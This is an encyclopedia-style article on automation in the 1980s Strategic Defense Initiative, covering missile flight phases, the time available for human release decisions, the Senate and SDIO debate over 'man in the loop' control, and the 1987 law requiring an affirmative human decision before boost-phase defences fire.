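# Automation in the Strategic Defense Initiative and the 1980s debate over autonomous missile defence

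## The programme and the automated defences before it

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was an American research programme that ran from 1983 to 1993 and looked for a way to stop Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. President Ronald Reagan announced it on 23 March 1983, and its opponents soon nicknamed it "Star Wars". The United States then had no working defence against long-range missiles and relied on deterring a Soviet nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate in kind. SDI's engineers were to find out whether satellites, rockets and beam weapons could destroy the missiles before they reached their targets.

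The size of that attack made computers central to the work. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in *SDI* (1988), a review for Congress, put the Soviet force at about 1,400 land-based intercontinental missiles with some 6,300 nuclear warheads, and 944 submarine-launched missiles with about 2,800 more. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to reach the United States. In that time the defence would have to find, track and hit thousands of warheads among far more decoys, which would require more decisions than officers could make by hand.

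### Reagan's speech and the founding of SDIO

Reagan raised missile defence only at the end of a long television address on military policy. According to the official account in *History Resources*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior officers, had urged him in February 1983 to give missile defence more weight. His own argument, in the *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), was more moral than technical. He granted that retaliation had kept the peace for more than three decades, but said it would be better to save lives than to avenge them. He asked the scientists who had invented nuclear weapons to find a way to make them "impotent and obsolete".

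In the speech, Reagan ordered a research effort whose ultimate goal was to eliminate the threat from strategic nuclear missiles, but he offered no design. He warned that the task might not be finished by the end of the century, and conceded that a country with both defences and offensive missiles could appear to be preparing an aggressive policy. He also promised to respect the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed, among other things, not to develop, test or deploy anti-missile systems in space.

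One team of experts then studied strategy, and another studied whether a missile defence could be built. The second team, the Defensive Technologies Study, was led by the former NASA administrator James Fletcher and is usually called the Fletcher panel. It concluded that new technologies justified a large research effort but not yet the development of a complete system, and it laid out a programme that would allow a decision in the early 1990s. The fifth volume of its study dealt with battle management, the computing that combines sensor reports, assigns weapons to targets and judges the results.

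The government started the programme in January 1984, and in April the Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run it, with Lieutenant General James Abrahamson of the Air Force as its first director. According to the Defense Department's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), the Fletcher panel had recommended $2,385 million for the first year, the department asked for $1,777 million, and Congress granted $1,400 million. SDIO divided its research into five areas: sensors; directed-energy weapons; kinetic-energy weapons, which kill by collision; systems concepts and battle management; and a final area covering the survival of the defence under attack, the hardness of its targets, and supporting technologies such as power supplies in space.

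### How an intercontinental missile flies

In the boost phase, the first minutes after launch, the missile's engines burn and lift it out of the atmosphere. The exhaust is hot enough for infrared sensors in high orbit to detect, and the missile still carries all its warheads. After the last engine burns out, a small manoeuvring stage, the post-boost vehicle or "bus", releases the warheads one at a time, turning to put each on its own path. It also releases any decoys.

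In the midcourse phase, by far the longest part of the flight, the warheads and decoys coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Without the decoys, this would be the easiest phase in which to defend. With no air to slow it, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so the defence has to tell them apart by other means, a problem engineers call discrimination. Discrimination is much easier in the terminal phase, because the atmosphere slows light decoys more than warheads. But that phase can last as little as 40 seconds, and an interceptor launched so late can protect only the area around it.

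A defence made of several layers can attack in each phase, and the boost layer is the most valuable because one hit there removes every warhead and decoy aboard the missile. By OTA's figures, the average Soviet land-based missile carried between four and five warheads, and the largest type, the SS-18, carried ten. As Hildreth of the Congressional Research Service reported in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), the Reagan administration also argued that boost-phase losses fall at random across the attack, so the attacker can no longer count on the right number of warheads reaching each target. But a boost-phase defence has to strike within minutes of launch and far from home, which in practice requires weapons in orbit.

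Layers also multiply one another's effect. If three layers each stop 80 percent of the warheads that reach them, one warhead in 125 gets through, or about 73 of the Soviet total of some 9,100. That might be very good for defending missile silos, but OTA thought that even a few tens of nuclear weapons on American cities would cause destruction without precedent. The calculation holds only if the layers fail independently. If all three depend on the same software, one fault could disable them together.

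### From a shield to "phased deployment"

Many Americans took Reagan to be promising a shield over the whole population, and he encouraged that belief. In August 1986 he described the research as a search for a way of "protecting people, not missiles". The officials who ran the programme had a more modest aim. The Defense Department wrote in its *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* that defences would enhance deterrence, not replace it. SDIO denied that it had ever sought a leakproof shield, and Abrahamson told OTA's staff in July 1987 that Reagan had not sought one either.

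The modest aim became the official plan in 1987. In July the Defense Acquisition Board, which reviews the Pentagon's weapons programmes, endorsed "phased deployment", and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger approved it in September. As Hildreth pointed out, this moved SDI from open-ended research into the Pentagon's ordinary process for developing weapons, but it was not a decision to deploy anything. The first phase would make Soviet planners doubt that an attack would succeed. The second would deny them the ability to destroy many military targets, and only the third would aim to eliminate the missile threat. OTA thought the first phase could be in place between 1995 and 2000 on very optimistic assumptions, and the third not before 2005 to 2015.

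Phase One's main military purpose was to keep enough American nuclear forces alive to retaliate. OTA judged that it might destroy from a few to a modest fraction of the attacking warheads. SDIO replied that a low rate of interception could still save a useful share of the targets if the defence chose well which ones to protect, and it proposed a tactic called adaptive preferential defence. In an example from the OTA review, 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets, with one warhead aimed at each of 500 targets and three at each of the other 500, and the defence has 1,000 perfect interceptors. If the defence fires at warheads at random, about 312 targets survive. If it first protects the 500 targets that face a single warhead, then uses the rest to defend other targets with three interceptors each, 666 survive.

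The doubling is real but conditional. The tactic helps defend silos and command posts, because saving only a fraction of them is still worthwhile, but it hardly helps defend cities, where a few hits anywhere do the damage. Decoys that pass for warheads would waste interceptors, and warheads that can manoeuvre would hide which target they are heading for. The tactic also requires a great deal of computing. The best assignment of interceptors depends on which warheads survive the boost layer, so machines would have to work it out during the battle.

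### The parts of the planned system

The main working parts of Phase One, with OTA's rough numbers, were these:

| Part | Number and place | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Warning satellites (Boost Surveillance and Tracking System) | Several, in very high orbit | Detect launches by the heat of the exhaust and alert the other parts |
| Space-based interceptors | Hundreds of carrier satellites a few hundred kilometres up, with about ten small rockets on each | Collide with missiles during boost and with post-boost vehicles |
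| Midcourse sensors | Tens of satellites or of rockets launched from the ground, or else sensors on the carrier satellites | Track warheads and predict where they will land |
| Ground-based interceptors (Exoatmospheric Reentry Vehicle Interceptor System, ERIS) | Thousands, in the United States | Collide with warheads in space, late in midcourse |
| Battle-management computers | Aboard satellites and on the ground | Combine the tracks, select targets and order weapons to fire |

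SDIO counted a new heavy launcher as a further element, because the satellites would weigh several million kilograms in all.

Lasers and particle beams, the weapons that had given "Star Wars" its popular image, belonged to the later phases. They were wanted for their speed. If the Soviet Union built missiles whose engines burned out sooner, rockets fired from orbit would arrive too late, but a laser beam would still reach the missiles in time. One design put powerful lasers on the ground and bounced their beams off mirrors in orbit towards rising missiles. Another idea was to use a particle beam as a sensor. A satellite would fire hydrogen atoms at objects coasting through space, and a heavy warhead, unlike a light decoy, would give off measurable neutrons. In 1988 OTA expected it to take several more years of research to learn whether such weapons were feasible.

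The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Report to Congress on the Strategic Defense System Architecture* (1988) placed a commander-in-chief for strategic defence at a command centre in the United States and promised "positive man-in-the-loop" control. At the time, "man in the loop" meant that a system could not fire without a human decision. Battle-management computers on every satellite and at every ground site would carry out the commander's orders. OTA wrote that humans would set the alert status and activate the system, but that once the battle began, computers would decide which weapons to use, when, and against which targets.

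### SAGE and Safeguard

By 1983 the United States had used computers in its strategic defences for a quarter of a century. The Air Force built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) in the 1950s to defend against Soviet bombers, and opened the first of more than twenty direction centres in 1958. Radars sent their readings over telephone lines to a very large IBM computer in each centre. The computer merged the readings into tracks, displayed them on screens and calculated where a fighter could intercept a bomber. It could then send steering orders by radio to the fighter's autopilot, or to Bomarc, an unmanned anti-aircraft missile.

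The word "semi-automatic" was accurate because officers judged whether an unknown aircraft was hostile, decided whether to attack it, and chose the weapon. They selected a track on the screen by pointing a light-sensitive "gun" at it, and the computer did the geometric calculations. A bomber took hours to cross the Arctic, which left them time to make a telephone call or check again.

Defence against ballistic missiles allowed no such time. Safeguard, the Army's anti-missile system of the 1970s, defended silos of American Minuteman nuclear missiles from a single site in North Dakota. It began operating in 1975, and the Army closed it in 1976 after Congress voted to end its operation. One radar detected warheads coming over the Arctic and another tracked them as they approached. Computers sorted the objects, assigned interceptors and guided them in flight. The interceptors, Spartan for use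 above the atmosphere and the very fast Sprint for the last seconds before impact, both carried nuclear warheads. People kept the authority to use those warheads and to bring the system to readiness. During an engagement they could do little but watch, because a Sprint had only seconds to reach its target.

The idea that a machine should run a nuclear battle from moment to moment predated SDI, but SDI set the machine a much larger task. OTA noted that the United States had experience of developing missile-defence software only for terminal defence. A boost layer would add complexity and technologies untested in battle, and a midcourse layer would probably make the software more complex than that of any existing system. Safeguard had also stood on American soil, next to what it protected, whereas much of SDI's machinery would be in orbit, where Soviet weapons could attack it and repair crews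 could not reach it.

### The end of the programme

As the Cold War ended, a defence against thousands of Soviet warheads lost its urgency. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced the aim to Global Protection Against Limited Strikes (GPALS), a defence against up to about 200 warheads from any source. Its orbiting layer was to consist of Brilliant Pebbles, small interceptors that could each find targets on their own. The Department of Defense Inspector General reported in *Brilliant Pebbles Program* (1994) that SDIO restructured the project because Congress had limited its development and funding. In May 1993 the Clinton administration renamed SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and turned it towards ground-based and shorter-range defences. SDIO had deployed no weapons. Abrahamson and Henry Cooper, two former SDIO directors, put the investment at $30 billion in the title of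 a September 1993 article, which the National Institute for Public Policy reprinted in *From the Archive* (2023).

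## The time between launch and interception

The boost layer of SDI left the least time for a human decision. A missile's engines burn for five minutes at most, and in that time the defence has to detect the launch, assess it, get permission to fire and bring a weapon to the target. The physicist Ashton Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, a background paper for OTA, thought that people would have no more than a minute to decide, so the defence would probably have to activate itself. He counted this among the problems that technology could not solve. The time available would depend on which missile the Soviet Union launched and which weapon the United States fired at it.

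### The steps of an interception

By 1984 American early-warning satellites could already detect a launch from the heat of rocket exhaust, so this step required no new invention. Detection still took time, because cloud can hide a missile until it has climbed about 10 kilometres and the defence also has to confirm the warning. In one example, Carter allowed about 30 seconds for the climb and the confirmation.

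Computers then have to work out how many missiles are rising, of what type and on what paths. A person or a program judges whether the attack is real, and someone permits the defence to fire. Only then can the defence assign weapons to targets and send the orders. In Phase One the carrier satellite would steer its interceptor towards the missile until the interceptor's sensor took over. That sensor would have to distinguish the missile's body from its exhaust flame, because hitting the flame would do no damage.

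After that the defence checks for a hit and, if there is still time, fires again. *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* (Bethe, Garwin and colleagues, 1984), an article by four physicists who opposed SDI, goes through a similar list and concludes that machines would have to run the whole sequence. It predicts that the boost phase would last less than 100 seconds by the time the United States could deploy a defence.

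A boost-phase defence has to hit a missile before its engines stop. The last few seconds of burning give the warheads much of the speed they need to reach the United States, so a hit just before burnout makes them fall far short, while the same hit a moment later would leave them, or their debris, on course.

### The time left to decide

Put as a sum, the time left for the release decision is

D = B − F − S − C

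where B is the time the engines burn, F is the interceptor's flight time, S is the delay before the sensors report the launch, and C is the time needed to assign targets and send orders.

The Christian Science Monitor's *People in the 'star wars' cockpit*, published in January 1988, gave figures for three of the four. The engines burn for at most 300 seconds, the interceptor needs 120 seconds or more, and the sensors take about 30. So

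D = 300 − 120 − 30 − C = 150 − C

If, for illustration, assigning targets and sending orders took 20 seconds, the commander would have 130 seconds. Computers could do part of that work while the commander was still deciding, so C would take up less time. Two minutes is enough for a second look at the screen and perhaps a short telephone call. But this is the best case, because it assumes the longest burn, 300 seconds, and the shortest flight, 120 seconds.

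### Why the SDI timeline left 28 seconds

The same newspaper report described a much stricter SDI timeline. Interceptors would leave their satellites about 58 seconds after the Soviet missiles began to rise. The sensors would register nothing for the first 30 seconds, so the commander would have 28 seconds to switch on the defence. By the simple calculation, an interceptor could leave as late as 180 seconds after launch and still arrive in time. The newspaper did not explain why the timeline had it leave about two minutes earlier.

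One likely reason is that the planners assumed a missile that burns out faster. The 300-second figure is for the liquid-fuelled SS-18. Solid-fuelled missiles burn out sooner, and the MX, the new American missile with ten warheads, took 180 seconds. Carter thought it reasonable to assume that Soviet missiles 15 to 20 years later would have burn times like the MX's. To hit such a missile before it burns out, an interceptor with a two-minute flight has to leave within 60 seconds of the missile's launch, which is almost exactly the figure in the timeline.

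Firing early also lets each carrier satellite reach further. An interceptor's reach is roughly its speed multiplied by its flight time, and the rocket in Carter's main example flew at 5 kilometres per second relative to its satellite. An interceptor fired 180 seconds after an SS-18 lifts off has 120 seconds to fly and can cover 600 kilometres. If fired after 58 seconds, it can cover about 1,210 kilometres, which gives it about four times the area. The extra reach matters because low satellites keep moving round the Earth, and only about 10 of the 240 in Carter's example could take part in a battle at any one moment. Delay therefore weakens the defence well before the last possible second, as the more distant interceptors progressively fall out of range.

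The first shot may also miss. *Summer Study 1985* (1985), by the Eastport Study Group, a panel that advised SDIO on computing, listed the delay between firing a rocket interceptor and learning whether it had destroyed its target as one of the weapon's drawbacks. Because of this delay, there is time for a second shot only if the first is fired early.

The commander would have to reach a judgement and give the order within the 28 seconds, probably without conclusive satellite data. Pentagon officials replied that the commander would rarely be taken completely by surprise, because in most crises there would be signs of trouble for days or weeks beforehand. Abrahamson, the director of SDIO, thought the boost layer would lose little if the decision came between 40 and 100 seconds after launch, that is, 10 to 70 seconds after the sensors' first report.

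A commander who already expects an attack needs less time to believe that one has begun, but must still judge whether the particular plumes on the screen are an attack, and can do that only after they appear. Congress had just passed a law requiring a human to start the firing. Ford Aerospace was building a prototype command centre with its own money, and its engineers were still investigating whether a human could start it in time for the boost phase.

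Time pressure is greatest for the first missiles. Once the commander has authorised the defence to fire, that authorisation can also cover later launches. In an attack spread over ten minutes or longer, more satellites would also move into position overhead. However, Carter saw few military disadvantages for the Soviet Union in launching all its land-based missiles within a few minutes.

### Missiles that burn faster

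The Soviet Union could change its missiles' burn time. Carter compiled figures for existing and possible missiles, and Bethe and colleagues adapted them in their own table. The last column below uses the same 120-second flight and 30-second sensor delay as before.

| Missile | Burn time (B) | Height at burnout | Time left to decide, before subtracting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 | 300 seconds | 400 km | 150 seconds |
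| Midgetman, a small American missile then in planning | 220 seconds | 340 km | 70 seconds |
| MX | 180 seconds | 200 km | 30 seconds |
| MX with a fast-burning booster (hypothetical) | 50 seconds | 90 km | −100 seconds |

The negative figure means that an interceptor would have to leave 70 seconds before its target did. Automation could save useful seconds against an SS-18 or an MX, but no computer could be fast enough to intercept a fast-burning missile in time. Even if the defence fired at the instant of launch, from a satellite directly overhead at 400 kilometres, the interceptor would have to fly at 6 kilometres per second to reach a burnout height of about 100 kilometres within 50 seconds, and Carter's flew at 5. Bethe and colleagues added that friction with the air would blind the homing sensor of an interceptor chasing a missile that burned out inside the atmosphere.

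Shortening the boost phase would have reduced a missile's payload surprisingly little. Carter cited studies done for the Defense Department in which a missile of about the MX's size burned out in under a minute and carried 25 percent less. A report prepared for the Fletcher panel was even less encouraging for the defence. As Bethe and colleagues described it, the report found that a missile could finish its boost and release its warheads within 60 seconds while giving up no more than 20 percent of its payload.

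Carter judged that fast-burning boosters would be a potent and perhaps decisive answer to almost every boost-phase scheme, but he estimated that the small Midgetman variants would cost $10 million to $15 million each, or two to three times as much per warhead as the MX. Some analysts welcomed the prospect because they thought the nuclear balance would be steadier if the defence pushed the Soviet Union away from large missiles with many warheads and towards small ones with a single warhead. In their view, the boost layer would then have been worth something even as it lost its ability to intercept missiles. Carter found that the experts disagreed less about the calculations than about whether an apparently fatal flaw should end the research so early.

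The defence could also aim at the bus after burnout. Carter estimated that interceptors would have about 500 seconds to reach the bus of an SS-18 or an MX. But a bus has small engines that fire only now and then, so finding it requires a different kind of sensor. Destroying the bus also doesn't stop any warheads it has already released. If a missile releases everything within a minute of launch, the defence loses the extra time as well.

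### High Frontier and firing before the launch

High Frontier, a private organisation whose leading advocate was General Daniel Graham, proposed firing before the missiles left the ground. In 1982 it put forward a shield of orbiting rocket interceptors that resembled SDI's later Phase One. Reason's *Battlestar America* described about 450 satellites carrying 40 interceptors each. Graham and Fossedal (1983) claimed in *A Defense That Defends…* that the United States could build a defence able to stop 98 percent of a Soviet missile attack.

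Carter's calculations were much less favourable to High Frontier. Its interceptors would leave their satellites at only 1 kilometre per second, so they could travel 300 kilometres during the 300-second burn of an SS-18. The satellites would orbit at an altitude of 600 kilometres and the SS-18 burns out at 400, so each interceptor would have to descend 200 kilometres, which limited its horizontal reach to about 220 kilometres. The United States would need thousands of satellites to cover the Soviet missile fields continuously, but by Carter's count the plan had 432. Against a missile like the MX, the interceptors would arrive too late even if they flew straight down.

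In High Frontier's only worked example, the interceptor left its satellite 53 seconds before the SS-18 left the ground and reached the missile seconds before burnout. The group did not explain how the defence would know the launch time in advance. Carter acknowledged that High Frontier might have meant to target the bus, but the example concerned the boost phase.

Such an early start does make up for a slow interceptor, but the commander would have to release the rockets on a forecast, before any plume was visible. Rockets cannot be reused once they have left the satellite, so a salvo fired on a wrong forecast would weaken the defence against a real attack and might also alarm Moscow.

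### What lasers would change

A laser beam crosses 4,000 kilometres in about a hundredth of a second, so F is close to zero. The time available against a single SS-18 is then 300 − 30 − C, or up to 270 seconds, and against a single MX-like missile it is up to 150 seconds. On these figures, a commander could take two minutes to decide and still have time left.

The gain is smaller against a mass attack, because a laser has to hold its beam on each missile long enough to burn through the skin before turning to the next. Carter analysed a design with a 20-megawatt laser and a mirror 10 metres across on each satellite. At an average distance of 2,000 kilometres, the beam would need 1.7 seconds per missile. The missiles would burn for 180 seconds, but the first 30 would go on confirming the warning and letting them climb. Each laser would then have 150 seconds to work and could destroy at most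 90 missiles. With 1,400 missiles rising together and most of the satellites on the wrong side of the Earth, the United States would need about 160 satellites in orbit.

That calculation allows no time for a human decision. If the commander took 30 seconds, each laser would have 120 seconds instead of 150, and the fleet would have to grow from 160 satellites to about 200. The United States could therefore give the commander time to decide by putting more lasers in orbit, but fast-burning missiles would make this impractical. The lasers would have only 20 to 40 seconds for the entire attack, and Carter estimated that 800 to 1,600 satellites would be needed even with no time allowed for a decision.

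Another proposal was to keep a beam weapon on Earth and launch it only when an attack began. The candidate was the X-ray laser, which would draw its power from a nuclear explosion and destroy itself as it fired. Submarines would have to carry it, and the nearest accessible waters, in the Arabian and Norwegian Seas, lay more than 4,000 kilometres from the Soviet silos. Bethe and colleagues calculated that even an ideal rocket would need about 120 seconds to lift the laser high enough for a line of sight to an MX-like missile at burnout. The missile's boost phase lasted 150 to 180 seconds, which could leave as little as 30 seconds for everything else. Carter thought the need for a human decision to launch would alone be enough to defeat such a system. By Bethe and colleagues' figures, the system would fail against a missile with a 60-second boost phase even if the decision took no time.

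Lasers belonged to the later phases, though, and the Office of Technology Assessment considered deploying them between 2005 and 2015. Until then, the boost layer would depend on rockets and so would have to work within the shorter times.

### The longer time in midcourse

Midcourse lasts 20 to 30 minutes, so if a commander took five minutes to decide whether to release weapons, the midcourse layer would still have at least 15 minutes to track and fire. The missile's speed is therefore no reason to automate that decision in this layer.

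The delay would still do damage, because the boost layer would have missed its chance and every surviving missile would have released its load. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense*, the Fletcher panel reportedly estimated that in an attack by 2,000 missiles, each would send 10 to 100 or more objects on to the later layers. At 100 objects per missile, the defence would face 200,000 objects and would have to examine more than 130 a second to check each one once in 25 minutes. People could therefore have time to permit the battle but not to choose the targets. Bethe and colleagues doubted that even the supercomputers expected in the mid-1990s could target every object in such a cloud.

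Submarine-launched missiles allow much less time. Bethe and colleagues estimated that their flight could take as little as eight to ten minutes and thought a Soviet attack might well begin with them. The Eastport Study Group said the missiles' midcourse phase could be extremely brief or absent, in which case the defence would have to stop them during boost, as they released their warheads, or in the last seconds before impact.

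## Who would decide to fire

Both sides in the SDI debate spoke of a "man in the loop", but the phrase can describe very different arrangements. Under shot-by-shot approval, a person approves each weapon fired at each missile. Under a single release, a person permits the whole defence to open fire, and computers then choose the targets and fire the weapons. Under automatic release, computers also decide to open fire, whenever sensor reports meet conditions that people programmed in advance.

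SAGE's officers had approved each interception, but that was never practical for the boost phase. If the Soviet Union launched its 1,400 land-based missiles together, and officers had 150 seconds to respond, the best case for a defence using rockets fired from orbit, they would have to approve more than nine engagements a second. At ten seconds per missile, this would require more than 90 officers, who would also have to avoid picking the same targets.

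The argument was about the release decision. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization planned for a human commander to make a single release decision, and the Office of Technology Assessment described the plan in the same way. Carter expected the lack of time to force automatic release, as did Bethe and his colleagues, and they all saw this as an objection to the whole idea.

### The Senate hearing of 1984

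In April 1984, soon after the programme began, members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked administration officials what part the President would play. The witnesses included George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, and Robert Cooper, the director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. They conceded that a boost-phase defence might have to react too fast for the President to take part. Senator Paul Tsongas of Massachusetts asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he was out of the decision, and Keyworth replied that he himself had not.

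Senator Joseph Biden of Delaware suggested that the President might make a mistake. Cooper answered that technology might make such a mistake impossible, and Biden retorted that he did not want Cooper running the programme. Until then the case for automation had rested on speed, but Cooper's answer implied the much larger claim that machines might also guard against a President's bad judgement.

### The official answer

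SDIO later gave a firmer answer. Abrahamson wrote to Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas that "man will make the final engagement decision," as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, and SDIO's 1988 report later promised "positive man-in-the-loop" control. Abrahamson evidently meant one decision for the whole defence rather than approval of each shot, because he allowed a single period for it, 40 to 100 seconds after launch.

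Abrahamson's range of times suits slow-burning missiles better than fast ones. If the commander decides at 100 seconds and the interceptor flies for 120, it arrives at 220 seconds at the earliest, which is 80 seconds before an SS-18 burns out but 40 seconds after a missile like the MX does. A decision at 40 seconds could be in time for both. His assurance was therefore reasonable for the heaviest Soviet missiles of the day, but much weaker for those SDI might have faced by the time it was ready.

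The official answer also left open which human would decide. Half a minute is hardly enough to reach a President and explain the situation. According to the Monitor, the President or other national command authorities might, in periods of high tension, authorize the defence's military commander in advance to start it, which is called predelegation. In peacetime, politicians might have to authorize it themselves, but SDI's researchers were not sure how this would work.

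Under predelegation, the President judges, over hours or days, whether a crisis is dangerous enough to hand over the authority to fire, and the commander then judges, within seconds, whether the plumes on the screen are an attack. This preserves some civilian control, because the President can keep the authority or take it back. But it does little against a surprise attack in a quiet period, when the commander would still have to reach politicians for permission. The boost layer would then probably act too late, leaving the later layers to intercept the missiles.

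The Eastport Study Group suggested that a purely defensive force may need less control than offensive forces do. The argument is strongest for the Phase One rockets, which destroy by collision. A rocket fired at a false target would hit nothing, whereas a nuclear missile fired by mistake could destroy a city. The argument is weaker if the target is real but harmless, such as a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew. It fails for the X-ray laser, because firing it requires a nuclear explosion.

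### Would the decision be human only in name?

Officials promised that a person would press the button. A critic could accept this and still object that the person would contribute nothing.

In the 28 seconds of the SDI timeline, a commander could not examine the satellite data independently. Computers would already have classified some heat sources as missiles, counted them and estimated where they were going. If the software mistook something harmless for a mass attack, the commander would see a mass attack on the screen and, with no time to look for other evidence, would have little chance of catching the mistake.

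However, the commander might also see the early signs of trouble on which Pentagon officials relied, such as rising political tension or the movement of conventional forces. These signs do not come from the warning satellites, so a fault in the satellites or their software would not corrupt them. They would also let the commander decide in advance what pattern of launches would justify opening fire. The commander would then need only to compare the screen with that pattern.

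But expecting an attack also makes a false alarm more convincing. The commander would be most likely to believe the screen during a crisis, when a mistake could be most dangerous. The political evidence would help most in quiet times. If hundreds of plumes appeared on the screen while relations between Washington and Moscow were calm, a person would have a good reason to doubt them that a program considering only the plumes would lack.

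The critics' charge is therefore too strong for peacetime, when a commander could use outside knowledge to refuse to fire. It is much closer to the truth in a crisis, when the commander already has authority to fire, expects an attack and has half a minute to check the computer's report. Even in peacetime, being able to refuse matters only if the defence holds its fire when nobody answers.

More time for judgement would have required more interceptors, and the same trade-off applies to current proposals. *The "Golden Dome"*, a study of space-based interceptors, estimates that a defence allowing 30 seconds to assess the situation would need 4,000 interceptors in orbit to protect the continental United States from one solid-fuelled missile. Allowing more time would raise that number substantially.

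### What people could do once firing began

In early 1988 very little was known about what people would do after the release. Dale Seastrom, who managed Ford Aerospace's SDI programmes, told the Monitor that to his knowledge virtually nobody had worked on how people would control the system. The computers and displays for its commanders were still vague concepts. Colonel Richard Paul of the Air Force's Electronics Systems Division called the extent of human control "a tough problem".

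Ford's prototype command centre in Colorado was meant to help answer such questions. Its engineers wanted to know what information a commander needs, how to display it, and whether people should have any role in choosing weapons. Ford had a commercial interest because it hoped for SDI contracts, but these were basic questions that SDIO had not settled.

In a battle-management report for SDIO, the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association judged that a team of officers could not run the many parts of a defensive battle, because too much information would arrive, too much of it would be uncertain, and events would move too fast. It expected the first system to be semi-automatic, with people making some of the decisions about which weapons to use, but it expected computers to take over those decisions eventually.

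This gave people a larger role than OTA's account of the battle did. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if people made their choices mainly during midcourse. Even in midcourse, officers could not choose among thousands of objects, but they could plausibly change the priorities the computers followed. They might order the defence to protect command posts before missile silos, for instance, or to keep some interceptors back for a second wave.

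To automate the remaining choices, engineers would have to reproduce officers' thinking in software. Paul said that a group of Air Force human-factors researchers was working on this. Human-factors research normally fits machines to their operators, but one purpose of this work was to learn how people decide so that a machine could decide instead. Human judgement would still shape the battle through the rules, but people would have written those years earlier, without knowing what the attack would look like.

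### The "people that launch" law

Late in 1987, Congress responded to the fear of automatic release with an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. Congressional aides called it the "PTL" amendment, for "people that launch". The Monitor described it as little noticed and did not name its sponsor. In his letter to Bumpers, Abrahamson wrote that the amendment did not conflict with the Pentagon's plans.

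The amendment became section 224 of Public Law 100-180, enacted on 4 December 1987. Its text appears in the notes to section 2431 of Title 10 in the U.S. Code's *Weapons development and procurement schedules* (2017), under a heading that calls for human decision-making in SDI's architecture. The law forbids every federal agency to "plan for, fund, or otherwise support the development of" any command system that would allow a defence against ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase to "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire except by affirmative human decision". The decision must come "at an appropriate level of authority".

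The word "affirmative" excludes a defence that fires unless somebody objects in time. The ban applies to development, so on a literal reading an agency could not build a fully automatic mode even if it promised to keep it switched off.

The law requires little else. A person must start the firing, but computers may choose every target afterwards. The law does not reserve the decision for the President, and the phrase "an appropriate level of authority" would allow him to delegate it to a commander in advance. It sets no minimum time for the decision and no standard of evidence, and it does not require that people be able to stop the defence once it has begun. It does not cover midcourse or terminal defences.

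The law also does not specify whether the human decision must come after the enemy's launch. Abrahamson's figures suggest he expected it to. But a commander might instead switch on the defence as a crisis worsened, perhaps days before any launch, and let the computers fire at any missiles that followed. A person would have made an affirmative decision, but the defence would then behave almost exactly as it would under automatic release. Whether this would satisfy section 224 depends on whether "initiate" means switching on the system or opening fire.

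### The law since 1987

Section 224, the human-decision rule, outlasted SDI, though Congress repealed two neighbouring sections of the same act. In 1996 it repealed one that had barred deploying a missile defence without specific authorisation by law, and in 2011 it repealed one on SDI contracts with foreign firms. Section 224 regained practical importance in December 2017, when Congress called for a layer of interceptors in space that could attack missiles during boost.

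In December 2024, Congress put its standing rules on missile defence into a new chapter of the U.S. Code and repealed many of the older provisions that the chapter replaced. One repealed section was also numbered 224, but it came from a 2002 act and concerned reports on flight tests. The official compilation of the 1987 law, the *National Defense Authorization Act*, still contained the human-decision rule in February 2025.

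By August 2025 the editors of the U.S. Code had replaced the rule's full text with a summary in the past tense, writing that it "prohibited" the development of such systems. The editors summarise many other old provisions in the same way and note when Congress has repealed one, so the past tense does not by itself mean that the rule had lapsed.

Section 224 now appears in the notes to the U.S. Code section *Weapon systems for which procurement funding requested in budget*. As of June 2026, those notes list no amendment or repeal of section 224, though they do list a repeal that Congress made to another part of the notes in the defence act of December 2025. The rule therefore appears to remain in force, with its wording unchanged since 1987.

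The December 2025 act did change broader missile-defence policy, bringing it into line with Golden Dome, President Trump's planned defence against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Strengthening Strategic Deterrence, Missile Defense, & National Defense Space Capabilities*. Vincent (2026) reported in *SDA hopes to keep certain decision-making authorities as Congress weighs its future* that the next annual act was still in draft on 15 September 2026. In May a subcommittee had proposed one section on missile defence for that act, in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The section dealt with buying munitions and did not change the human-decision rule.

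Nothing in section 224 except its heading limits it to SDI, so on a plain reading it would also govern any Golden Dome interceptors that attack missiles during boost. It predates the Pentagon's general policy on autonomous weapons by 25 years. Senator Dan Sullivan's bill for the new programme, the *GOLDEN DOME Act of 2025*, would add a requirement for "a clear human chain of command". That is a weaker safeguard because a chain of command establishes who is responsible for the defence without requiring any of those people to decide before it fires.

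## What the battle-management computers had to do

Once a commander had authorised the defence to fire, computers would have to turn a large volume of sensor readings into orders for individual weapons, and continue as long as any warhead was in flight. The Office of Technology Assessment divided this work into functions that recur in every phase of the battle. In one of its hypothetical examples, the computers assign interceptors 7888 and 7930 to missile 754, order the satellite carrying them to check both, and send it their flight plans. The computers would manage many such engagements at once, against rising missiles, warheads coasting through space, and weapons sent to destroy the defence's satellites.

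### From sensor reports to tracks

The computers first had to detect missile launches by their heat. OTA described a simplified procedure in which a satellite scans the Soviet Union region by region and records every source bright enough to be a missile. If a source appears in the same region in three consecutive scans, the program counts it as a launch. Waiting for three scans filters out brief flashes but delays detection. The procedure also does not account for missiles that move from one region to the next, so a real version would need more steps.

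The computers have to use these reports to build tracks, which are records of each object's position and motion over time. An infrared telescope measures an object's direction but not its distance, so the computers need sightings from two satellites to fix a position where the lines of sight cross. They also have to pair the right sightings. If two satellites each see the same two warheads, there are two ways to pair the sightings, and the wrong one can place both warheads where there is nothing. In a tight cluster of several hundred objects, the number of possible pairings is enormous. OTA thought that how well the computers did this could strongly affect how well the whole defence performed.

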